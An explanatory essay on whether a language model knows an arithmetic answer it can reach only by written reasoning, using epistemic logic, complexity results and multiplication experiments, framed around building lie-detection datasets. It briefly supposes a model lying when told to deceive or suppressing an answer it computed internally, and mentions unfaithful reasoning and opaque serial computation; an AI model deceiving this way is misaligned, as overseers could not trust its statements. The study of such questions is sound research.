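# Whether a language model knows an answer it could compute but has not yet computed

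## What is the difference between answering at once and reasoning first?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. When asked a question, it can answer immediately or write out some steps first. On many questions, especially in mathematics, the model gets the answer wrong when it replies immediately but right when it reasons first. If it can reach the right answer by writing a few lines, did it already know that answer when it gave the wrong one? This matters to researchers who build lie detectors for language models, because they need examples of lies, and a false answer is a mistake rather than a lie if the model did not know better.

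Suppose a user asks a model for 347 × 682 and tells it to reply with the number alone. The model answers 236,254, but the correct product is 236,654. When the user lets it work through the problem, the same model writes that 347 × 600 = 208,200, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 2 = 694, then adds the three to get 236,654. For 7 × 8, it answers 56 without writing out any steps.

This model is an invention, and a weak one by current standards. According to Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, most models now solve over 90% of three-digit products without written steps. With four-digit numbers, their thirteen models ranged from 31.5% to 99.3%, and they put five-digit products out of reach of the frontier models of the time. For a stronger model, then, the reader can imagine longer numbers. The error itself is realistic. In an arithmetic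 demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave 299 × 89 as 26,911, one wrong digit away from the true 26,611, and got it right once the prompt contained worked examples. (Both figures were the last lines of longer replies, so neither was an immediate answer.)

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a fixed stack of layers. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) gives the standard description. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw information from the positions before it, and a small network then updates each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible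 next token and outputs one token. This whole run is called a forward pass. The new token joins the text, and the next forward pass begins.

A model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) lists 28 layers for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 64 for one with 32 billion. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can do in one pass when each step needs the result of the last, though how much arithmetic fits within that limit is a separate question.

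A model can get around the limit with written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer and can then read back. When the model writes 27,760, that result becomes input that all its layers can process when computing later tokens. With a hundred tokens of reasoning, a 28-layer model can run up to 2,800 layers one after another. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, so the model runs only 28 layers before producing its first token.

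Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses the numbers it writes down. They trained a small model to multiply, once with written steps and once without. It was close to perfect with the steps, but its accuracy began to fall at three digits by three digits without them. When they changed a written carry from 2 to 4 in the middle of 8493 × 7, the model used the altered digit and wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. Such changes did not always affect the answer. When one factor was 1, for instance, the model tended to copy the other factor and ignore the carry. Accuracy held up when Zhu and colleagues removed the words and left only numbers and symbols, so in this task the model relies on the stored values and hardly at all on the words around them.

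Larger models also depend on their written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of four open models with meaningless filler. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the share of right answers fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved the problems they could do without writing.

The written steps are not necessarily a faithful record of what happens inside the network. Alona Fyshe, reviewing the evidence in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), reports that when researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply on hard tests but barely changed on easy ones. A model that explains at length why 7 × 8 is 56 may well not need the explanation to get the answer, whereas the model in the example needs the steps to multiply 347 by 682.

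### Why a direct answer is not strictly one pass

The common description of a direct answer as the product of a single forward pass oversimplifies both how the model processes the question and how it produces the answer.

A model does not take in a question one token after another. It processes the whole prompt in parallel, keeps what it has computed at each position, and only then generates its reply token by token, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) and Liu and colleagues both describe. The pass that yields the first token of the answer therefore includes work at every position of the question, and later positions can draw on that work. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a clear case. They studied a tiny two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication from examples with worked steps, which its trainers removed little by little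 until only question and answer remained. It solved every problem with nothing written in between. Inside, it computed products of pairs of digits, kept them at earlier positions and fetched them as it wrote each digit of the result. So a model can have intermediate results without writing any down. (A model of the same size that saw only questions and answers from the start got less than 1% right.)

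The answer itself usually takes several tokens, and so several passes. How many depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, note that Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Written without its comma, 236654 therefore takes six passes in a Qwen model and two in the others.

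During the later passes the model can read the digits it has already written, but these are parts of the answer and do not record the steps towards it. The digits 236, for example, do not contain the intermediate result 27,760. Writing order also makes the task harder. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) point out in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models write numbers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the model must write the leading digit before the units, but a carry that starts in the units makes that digit 4 instead of 3.

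The same dependence shows up in the running example. By the schoolbook method, which Bai and colleagues set out as a formula, the hundreds digit comes from three products of single digits plus whatever carries over from the tens:

(7 × 6) + (4 × 8) + (3 × 2) + 6 = 86

The model should write 6 and carry 8. If it took the incoming carry to be 2, it would reach 82, write 2 and still carry 8. The result would be exactly 236,254, with every other digit correct. A given model may not go wrong in this way, but the example shows how one slip in an unwritten step can leave an answer that looks almost right.

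Kurtulush says that his term "single pass" is shorthand, since an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* passes. His direct condition is meant to remove the scratchpad, which lets a model write an intermediate result and read it back. On most of his tests, he capped direct replies at 32 tokens and replies with reasoning at 2,048. Because 32 tokens leave room for a line of working, the direct condition also relies on the instruction to answer directly. He also used only models without a hidden reasoning phase. This was sensible, because some products let a model write at length out of the user's sight before it replies, and such a reply is not a direct answer, though it may look immediate.

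### The four cases

A researcher can ask a model the same question twice under a neutral prompt, one with no instruction, pressure or incentive to answer falsely. The model must answer directly the first time and may reason in writing the second time. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether each answer is correct. The counts below are for Kurtulush's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. He reports the two counts for cases where only one answer is correct, and the other two are estimates based on his accuracy figures.

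| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right directly** | about 550 (like 7 × 8) | 44 |
| **Wrong directly** | 80 (like 347 × 682) | about 125 |

When the model is right both directly and after reasoning, it has the answer available at once, so we don't need to consider what it could have worked out. If it later says that 7 × 8 is 54 because someone has told it to deceive, that reply is plausibly a lie. When it is wrong both ways, it has never shown that it can reach the right answer, so these results give no reason to say that it was withholding one. The 44 questions that it got right directly and wrong after reasoning are odd, but the direct replies were true, so they raise no difficulty here.

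The remaining questions are those the model got wrong when it answered at once but right after reasoning, such as the product of 347 and 682. One can say that it already knew the product, since it reached 236,654 without outside help or new information, or that it did not, since it had not yet done the multiplication. The accuracy figures are consistent with both descriptions.

This group is small on MMLU but very large on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the same model scored 23.1% directly and 91.1% with reasoning. The 68-point gap means that at least 68% of the questions belong in the disputed group. The gap was still 65 points when Kurtulush used a version of the test with different names and numbers, so memory of the published questions does not explain it.

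A single pair of answers is weak evidence about one question, though. Kurtulush ran each question once in each condition, and a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice test is right a quarter of the time, so some of the 80 and some of the 44 will be luck. It is safer to call a question reasoning-only if the model reliably gets it right with written reasoning and does not reliably get it right when answering directly. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern with six-digit products.

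### What is true and what the model knew

Anyone who uses such questions to study lying needs to establish which answer to each question is true and whether the model knew it.

Arithmetic problems such as 347 × 682 have the advantage that their correct answers are beyond dispute. Answer keys in other subjects can be poor. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports checks suggesting that roughly a third of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice set that researchers have used in lie-detection work, may have wrong or ambiguous labels.

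The product is 236,654 for every model, but whether a model knows this depends on the model and the moment. A strong model may have the number ready at once, a weaker one may need three lines of working, and a still weaker one may never reach it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, also separates what is true from what a model believes. It measures accuracy by comparing what a model believes with the truth, and honesty by comparing what the model states with what it believes. A model that believes the product is 236,254 and says so is inaccurate but honest. A dataset's knowledge label, which records whether the model knew the answer, therefore can't be copied from the answer key.

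### The argument that a wrong direct answer is no lie

The usual definition of lying makes belief decisive. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar states something that he or she believes to be false, and intends the listener to believe it. Someone who sincerely says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and is mistaken, has said something false without lying. Applied to reasoning-only questions, this gives a short argument:

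1. To lie, a speaker must believe that the statement it makes is false.
2. It must hold that belief when it makes the statement. Finding out afterwards does not count.
3. A model that needs written steps to reach the right answer does not hold that belief when it answers directly.
4. Therefore its wrong direct answer is not a lie.

If the argument is sound, 236,254 is a mistake, even though the same model could have corrected it a moment later, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The premise most open to challenge is that a model which needs written steps lacks the belief, because it bases a claim about what a model believes on what the model can do. The other two can also be challenged, and all three are tested below.

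## Does being able to work out an answer count as knowing it?

Someone who rejects the third premise can point out that the model had both factors, the times tables and a method for combining them, which was everything it needed to multiply 347 by 682. Logicians faced the same dispute long before language models, because in the standard logic of knowledge an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

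### Logical omniscience

That logic goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In its usual modern form, an agent's information rules out some ways the world could be and leaves others open, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the possibilities left open. Someone who knows that today is Friday or Saturday has ruled out every possibility in which it is Thursday, and so knows that it is not Thursday. If K *p* stands for "the agent knows that *p*", the closure principle follows:

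If K *p* and K (*p* → *q*), then K *q*.

The proof is that if *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both true in every open possibility, then *q* must also be true in all of them. The same step can be repeated from *q*, so the principle covers everything that anyone could derive from what the agent knows. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows that 347 × 682 = 236,654, along with every other product. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

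Closure seems plausible for a single step, since someone who knows that 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 2 = 694 can easily work out that 347 × 82 = 28,454. But the principle sets no limit on the number of steps, so it also applies to a chain of a billion. Real reasoners need time and somewhere to keep their intermediate results, and they make mistakes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of someone who knows the rules of chess but not whether White can force a win. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, he adds that an omniscient agent would have no need to think over facts it already knew, although philosophers spend most of their time doing this.

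Hintikka considered, but did not favour, a milder reading in which K marks what follows from the agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. On this reading, the logic is correct about 347 × 682, but it no longer describes what the agent knows.

### Repairs to the logic

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, took up the milder reading and distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from what it believes. When the model in the example answers directly, it believes only implicitly that the product is 236,654. That sounds right, but implicit belief still covers every theorem of arithmetic, and the logic does not distinguish a product that can be worked out in three lines from a theorem that takes centuries to prove.

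*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, makes explicit knowledge depend on awareness. Roughly, someone must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it, so explicit knowledge of *p* requires both K *p* and awareness of *p*. This works well for a person who has never heard of prime numbers, but badly for multiplication, because the model can understand the sentence "347 × 682 = 236,654" without having computed the product. If understanding is enough for awareness, the model already knows the product. The formal definition lets a theorist choose any set of sentences for the agent to be aware of, so the theorist can leave this one out, but only by deciding beforehand that the model does not know it.

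Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, a paper of 1994, gave awareness more content by tying it to computation. They divide an agent's state at any moment into an algorithm A and the data *d* that the algorithm works on. Given a sentence *p*, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know *p* to be true, and "?" means that it cannot work out whether it knows. The definition is then:

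The agent has algorithmic knowledge of *p* if and only if A(*p*, *d*) = "Yes".

If any answer an algorithm returned counted as knowledge, an agent whose algorithm always returned "Yes" would know everything. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the result as belief unless the algorithm is sound, meaning that its definite answers are never wrong. They also insist that the algorithm be part of the agent's state. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always replies "Yes" or one that always replies "No" is right, but an agent that can run both does not have the answer unless it can tell which one to use. For the same reason, a model's ability to output the digits 236654 is not by itself evidence that it knows the answer, since it could output any other six digits too.

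Under this definition, the model knows the product if A includes the written steps, but not if A covers only what the model does in a direct answer. Halpern and colleagues require A to finish within one round, their basic unit of time, and would split a longer computation over several rounds. But they let whoever models the agent choose a convenient length for a round. A round could be one direct answer or a whole reply with reasoning, so the definition makes the disagreement precise but does not resolve it.

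In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already has, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief. People can think about only a few of their beliefs at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. Philosophers call the rest standing or dispositional beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute even when she is not thinking about birds.

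Speed is a poor guide to whether someone has a dispositional belief or only a disposition to believe, a distinction Audi draws. Aaronson observes that most of his readers have come across the fact that 91 is not prime but may need a while to recall it, whereas they have never come across the fact that 83,190 is not prime but will agree at once. In Audi's terms, they have a dispositional belief about 91 and only a disposition to believe about 83,190. A language model may well have a dispositional belief that 7 × 8 = 56. It has at best a weak disposition to believe the answer to 347 × 682, because considering the question won't produce the belief unless the model also does the multiplication.

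### The case for counting computable answers as known

These distinctions all allow us to say that the model did not know the product. Aaronson's essay gives a good argument for the opposite view. Someone who asks "Do you know Spanish?" is asking whether the other person has an internal method for handling a very large range of sentences in a reasonable time, not whether they have already gone through a list of sentences. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is of this kind, including the knowledge we use to answer factual questions.

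Aaronson supports the suggestion with a puzzle about prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Its digits would fill about 30,000 pages, but nobody thinks a mathematician must have read them to know the number. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" also picks out exactly one number, and a program could be written that is certain to find it. Yet mathematicians would not call it a known prime. Aaronson explains the difference by speed: a fast method can produce the first number's digits from its formula, but no method is provably as fast for the second.

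By Aaronson's standard, the model appears to know the answer if it can reliably carry out schoolbook multiplication. This method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps, which for 347 × 682 means nine single-digit products and some adding.

However, everyday speech does not clearly support Aaronson when the question is about a single fact. A pupil who needs a pencil to multiply 347 by 682 would more naturally say that she can work out the answer than that she knows it. Aaronson also raises objections to his own proposal. One is that a question belongs to many families at once. Whether 432,150 is prime is hard to settle if you treat it as an arbitrary large number, but trivial if you notice the final zero. Another is that "efficient", in computer science, describes how the work grows as questions get longer, so it does not strictly apply to a single question. Perfect play on an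 ordinary chessboard would take something like 10^60 steps, but that number is fixed, so the definition of efficiency does not rule it out. Aaronson replies that growth rates usually predict what is feasible in practice. Even so, he concludes that complexity theory has not come close to a satisfying account of knowledge.

Cryptographers have a stricter test for when a machine knows something it could produce. In a proof of knowledge, one machine, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret, such as a way of assigning true and false to the variables of a long logical formula that makes the formula true. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992), which builds on earlier work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, defines "knows" using a third program, an extractor. The extractor may question the prover as often as it likes, from any point in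 a conversation. If an efficient extractor can get the secret this way, the prover counts as knowing it, whether or not it would ever have output the secret unprompted.

Bellare and Goldreich also allow the extractor more time when the prover succeeds less often. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability *p*, the extractor must still always recover the secret, but its average running time may grow in proportion to 1/*p*, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. A prover that succeeds one time in a thousand therefore still knows the secret, though extracting it may take a thousand times as long. In many simple protocols, a prover with no knowledge can pass half the time by luck, so Bellare and Goldreich count only success above that rate as a sign of knowledge.

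A user who gets 236,654 by telling a language model to show its working acts like an extractor. But the definition gives absurd results for problems that are easy to compute. An efficient extractor can multiply, so it could print 236,654 without asking the model anything. It could do the same with any prover, so even an object that can't compute would count as knowing the product. To avoid this, the extractor would have to be limited to asking questions and copying replies, so that the model does any multiplication itself.

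For cryptographers' purposes, it does no harm to say that someone knows a solution they could easily compute. In one of Bellare and Goldreich's examples, Alice will send Bob a solution only once she is convinced that he already knows it, so that her message tells him nothing new. If Bob could easily have computed the solution, her message still tells him nothing useful. But the difference between having an answer and being able to get it matters when judging whether a speaker lied, because that depends on what the speaker believed while speaking.

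### The missing cut-off

Anyone who counts computable answers as known also has to say how much computation is allowed. Encryption commonly relies on 2,048-bit numbers, about 617 decimal digits long, that are each the product of two large primes. Trying one divisor after another would eventually find those primes, and a model that can do long division could in principle do this. If being able to work out an answer is enough for knowing it, the model already knows the primes, even though finding them this way would take far longer than the Sun will last.

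Aaronson can exclude this case because neither trying every divisor nor the faster methods he describes are efficient. But his criterion distinguishes between families of questions, so it doesn't settle whether an answer that takes forty tokens of reasoning is known and one that takes forty thousand is not. He also says there is no sharp boundary between what people know right away and what they could know after significant thought.

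We also can't say that a model knows only the answers that require no computation. Even answering 7 × 8 takes a pass through every layer of the network, so by that standard the model would know nothing.

### Access depends on the question

Stalnaker argued in 1991 that it is too simple to say an agent either has or lacks an answer, as the accounts so far mostly do. In his example, which Aaronson repeats, many people can say after a moment that 43 × 37 = 1,591 is true, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. The same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, even though the answer, 43 and 37, rests on the same fact.

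Likewise, a reasoner can show that 347 × 682 is not 236,254 without having any idea what the correct product is. An old check called casting out nines adds up a number's digits, repeating this with each result until one digit is left. It reduces 347 to 5 and 682 to 7, and the product of 5 and 7, 35, to 8. The correct answer must therefore also reduce to 8, but 236,254 reduces to 4.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask their readers for an English word that ends in "-mt". Most people have to think, and some give up. The answer is "dreamt", which they all knew how to spell. If someone had told them that "dreamt" ends in "-mt", they might have replied that they already knew. Elga and Rayo conclude that people already had the information and that solving the puzzle made it accessible for a new purpose. They compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which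 contains the same listings ordered by number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books because they could find the name behind a number without searching hundreds of pages.

They therefore propose to describe an agent with an access table, which lists the situations in which the agent might need information and what is immediately available to it in each. For the model in the running example, part of the table might look like this:

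| What the user asks for | What the model has available |
|---|---|
| 347 × 2, number alone | 694 |
| 347 × 682, number alone | A number of the right size, with most digits right |
| 347 × 682, with written steps | 236,654 |

Such a table might explain anything if the theorist keeps adding rows, so Elga and Rayo say the rows should be fine enough to account for what the agent does and coarse enough to describe it systematically. Separate rows for direct answers and answers with reasoning easily meet that standard, because a table that merged them would not show the 68-point gap between them in Kurtulush's results on grade-school word problems.

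With an access table, we also don't need to know whether the model had stored an answer or computed it on the spot. Elga and Rayo borrow the logician Rohit Parikh's analogy of a customer who wants a book quickly and does not care whether it comes from a warehouse or a fast printer. Audi disagrees, because the difference between a belief already held and one newly formed is central to his view. The dispute matters for 7 × 8 but not for 347 × 682, where the model has neither a stored product nor a fast enough way to compute one.

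The "-mt" puzzle doesn't show that the model knew the product all along. Someone reminded of "dreamt" would naturally reply "I knew that already", but the same reply would be strange from someone who has just learned that 347 × 682 is 236,654, because that person knew only the factors and the method. Even with "dreamt", a person who says in good faith that no word ends in "-mt" has made a mistake, despite having known the word since childhood. So information that is present but out of reach does not by itself make a false answer a lie.

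### The network and its scratchpad

Perhaps the knowledge is partly outside the network. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include objects outside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. In a parallel case, Inga recalls the same address from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They require that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there.

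A language model's written reasoning has some of these features. The model can read back every token it has written, and in the experiments described earlier it often relied on a written carry even after researchers changed it. One could therefore count the network and its scratchpad together as the knower, and say that this larger system can easily multiply 347 by 682.

That fairly describes what the system can do, but it doesn't mean the system contains the answer in advance. Otto's notebook already contains the address when he sets out, whereas the scratchpad is empty when the model receives the question and contains 27,760 only after the model writes it. Clark and Chalmers do mention long multiplication with pen and paper as an example of thinking that uses the environment, but this supports only the weaker claim that a process can extend beyond the head, not that a belief can be stored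 there. Someone who has pen and paper but hasn't started writing does not yet believe anything about the product.

Telling the model to give only the number also takes away its scratchpad. It is like asking Otto for the address while his notebook is locked in another room. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, he loses some of his beliefs without it, and a network with a scratchpad is likewise a different knower from the same network without one. A claim about what the model knows is incomplete unless it specifies how much the model may write.

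### Knowledge relative to a budget

*Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (Ho, 2001) builds a logic that replaces "the agent knows *p*" with a more complete claim, that the agent, if asked about *p*, can reliably derive the answer within *n* units of time. What the agent knows now is the case where *n* is zero. The logic includes time limits for a practical reason, since a chess player, for example, has to act on what they can work out before the next move is due.

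The word "reliably" excludes luck. The thesis section *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* gives the example of a shooter who once hits a target a kilometre away by accident, which does not mean the shooter has the ability to hit it. For language models, the condition must allow for chance, because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) made a similar change to algorithmic knowledge, allowing for randomized algorithms that are sometimes wrong and treating their answers as evidence.

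For a language model, the natural resource to limit is the reasoning budget, the number of tokens of written reasoning it may use before it answers. This gives a definition:

A model knows the answer to a question at budget *b* if it answers correctly with probability at least *t*, under a neutral prompt and using at most *b* reasoning tokens.

Suppose a researcher sets *t* at 0.9 and asks a model for 347 × 682 a hundred times with no reasoning tokens and a hundred times with up to 60, which is roughly enough for the three partial products and their sum if each digit is a token. The model is right 4 times without reasoning and 97 times with it. On these figures it knows the product at a budget of 60 and does not know it at a budget of 0, so the claims that it already knew the product and that it did not are both true if each specifies its budget. A reasoning-only question is one whose answer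 the model knows at some larger budget but not at zero. The factors of a 2,048-bit number need no separate rule, because trial division would not find them at any budget anyone could supply.

The threshold *t* has to be well above what guessing would achieve, for the reason that Bellare and Goldreich gave. Repeating the question does not always expose a guess. If the researcher makes the model choose its most probable token every time, the model will normally give the same answer in all hundred trials, and a lucky guess will look like perfect knowledge. Rewording the question or changing the numbers is a better test, in line with Aaronson's advice to think about families of questions.

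A larger budget can also make a model's answers worse. Kurtulush's model got some questions right only when it answered directly. Some of those were probably luck, but a model can also reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one. It may then count as knowing something at budget 0 but not at budget 2,048, which is odd. A researcher can avoid this by testing several budgets up to *b* and counting the best result.

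The definition leaves open which budget matters when someone accuses the model of lying. The obvious candidate is the budget the model had when it gave the false answer, which is zero for a direct answer, but that is a claim about lying and needs its own defence. Success rates also measure only the model's outputs, so a model that computed 236,654 internally and then suppressed it, even under a neutral prompt, would wrongly count as not knowing the product. Nor does failing to know that the answer is 236,654 mean that the model believes it is 236,254. The model may have no view and just produce six plausible digits.

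Finally, the budget counts only tokens, but the model's layers compute even when it writes no reasoning. What a model knows at budget zero therefore depends on how much it can work out before it writes anything.

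## What can a model work out before it writes anything?

Complexity theorists have worked out which kinds of problems a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. Multiplication isn't one of them, so the model's failure at 347 × 682 needs another explanation.

### The limit set by depth

The proofs treat a language model as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in some zeros and ones and output a single zero or one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen in sequence. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so placing more of them side by side adds no depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same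 however long the input gets and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing anything first. The proof is roughly that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do everything one layer does, including attention over the whole text. A model has a fixed number of layers, so stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

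The proof assumes that each internal value's precision, measured in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds at most a constant number of bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model could use.

Some problems seem to need more depth as they get longer. Suppose someone has to work out the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements. Following the list takes one step per rearrangement. A parallel computer can do better by combining the rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of a thousand. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and most theorists believe that no fixed depth of threshold gates is enough. (This is the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, NC¹.)

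Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small models on this task. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. With written steps, they did well. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more information during training, the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate orders without writing them down before answering. These models did not solve the task, which suggests that the written steps helped by allowing extra computation.

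Written reasoning gets around this limit. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call the result a greater "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens written. They proved that, if the conjecture holds, no model of fixed depth and polynomial width can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. A five-layer model of fixed width can do it by writing out the steps. (To keep the proof simple, they used arithmetic modulo a prime number.)

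The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the model gains little if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The intuition, from Li and colleagues, is that so few scratchpads of that length are possible that a circuit could try them all at once. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the question's length, the model can follow any procedure that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the five cups. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer.

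All these limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, and a real model may solve short cases easily. Ten rounds of pairing could well fit into 28 layers. The limits also assume the standard design, in which a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A different design might let a model do many more steps without writing anything. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* therefore proposes a way to measure the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text.

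### Multiplication is within the limit

Most of the schoolbook method for 347 × 682 can be done in parallel. None of the nine single-digit products depends on another. Added up by column, from the units leftwards, they give 14, 64, 80, 48 and 18. Only the carries remain, and a circuit can work those out in parallel too. In 147 + 255, a carry reaches the hundreds if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more. A circuit can check both conditions at the same time. Longer numbers add more conditions but don't require a deeper circuit, and Li and colleagues cite earlier proofs that multiplication is in TC⁰.

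Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of any length without written steps, provided that its width grows with the square of the number of digits. If precision stays constant, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can multiply numbers of every length.

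It is debatable which assumption fits real models. Feng, Yang and colleagues count 32-bit numbers as logarithmic precision, because 32 is about the right scale for a text of 100,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues count 16-bit and 32-bit numbers as constant. The choice makes no difference for the running example, because a large enough network could store the answers for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers.

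These proofs show that a network with the right weights exists. They don't show that training will find those weights.

### What training finds

Bai and colleagues trained small models on four-digit multiplication. A two-layer model that had learned from worked steps could do the task, but a 12-layer model trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products right.

The failing models still got about 80% of the individual digits right, so they were not guessing blindly. They learned the units, tens and leading digit first and the hundreds later, but they never mastered the four digits in between. Middle digits are hard because each one depends on many products and carries. The wrong digit in 236,254 is in the hundreds column, which combines more products than any other.

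Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each meant to improve its predictions slightly. Bai and colleagues found that this process got stuck once the models had learned the easy digits. They then trained the two-layer model to also predict, for each digit, the column total including the carry, which is 86 for the hundreds in the running example. This brought its accuracy to 99%, even though it never saw any worked steps.

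*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. That may be the better account of multiplication itself, but a language model receives its questions as a line of text, so it still has to overcome the difficulty.

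Bai and colleagues gradually removed the worked steps, a method they took from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). Deng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the model got 29% of four-digit products right and no nine-digit ones. After training with the gradual method, it got 99% of nine-digit products right, although the worked steps for each had originally taken 246 tokens.

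The model still could not drop all its steps for eleven-digit numbers. On grade-school word problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, improved from 38% to 51% without written steps but reached 68% with them. Even so, one copy of a network may need written steps to find a nine-digit product that another copy with the same layers can easily give directly.

### Why the leading digit comes too early

Both teams made the task easier by writing every number backwards, so 347 × 682 = 236654 becomes 743 × 286 = 456632. The model then writes the units digit first, and that digit depends only on 7 × 2. When it reaches the hundreds digit, it can use what it computed in the passes for the units and tens.

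A chatbot writes numbers from left to right, so carries cause the same problem in multiplication as in 147 + 255. Changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 333 × 900 is 299,700, but 333 × 901 is 300,033. To be sure of the first digit, the model must work out all the carries before it writes anything, instead of spreading the work over several passes.

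A rough estimate is often enough. Rounding 347 × 682 to 350 × 680 gives 238,000, which has the correct first two digits. But an estimate doesn't help with the hundreds digit, so a model that relies on one can easily produce a number of the right size with a mistake in the middle.

### Combining two facts

Models also struggle to combine facts without writing anything. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps inside LLaMA-2 models by measuring changes in the models' internal activity on 45,595 prompts of this kind.

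For the first step, they compared prompts that described Stevie Wonder with prompts that did not. The description strengthened the internal trace of his name in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second step, they strengthened that trace artificially, and in about 60% of cases the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when a question about his mother uses his name. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The evidence is fairly weak overall but strong for some kinds of question.

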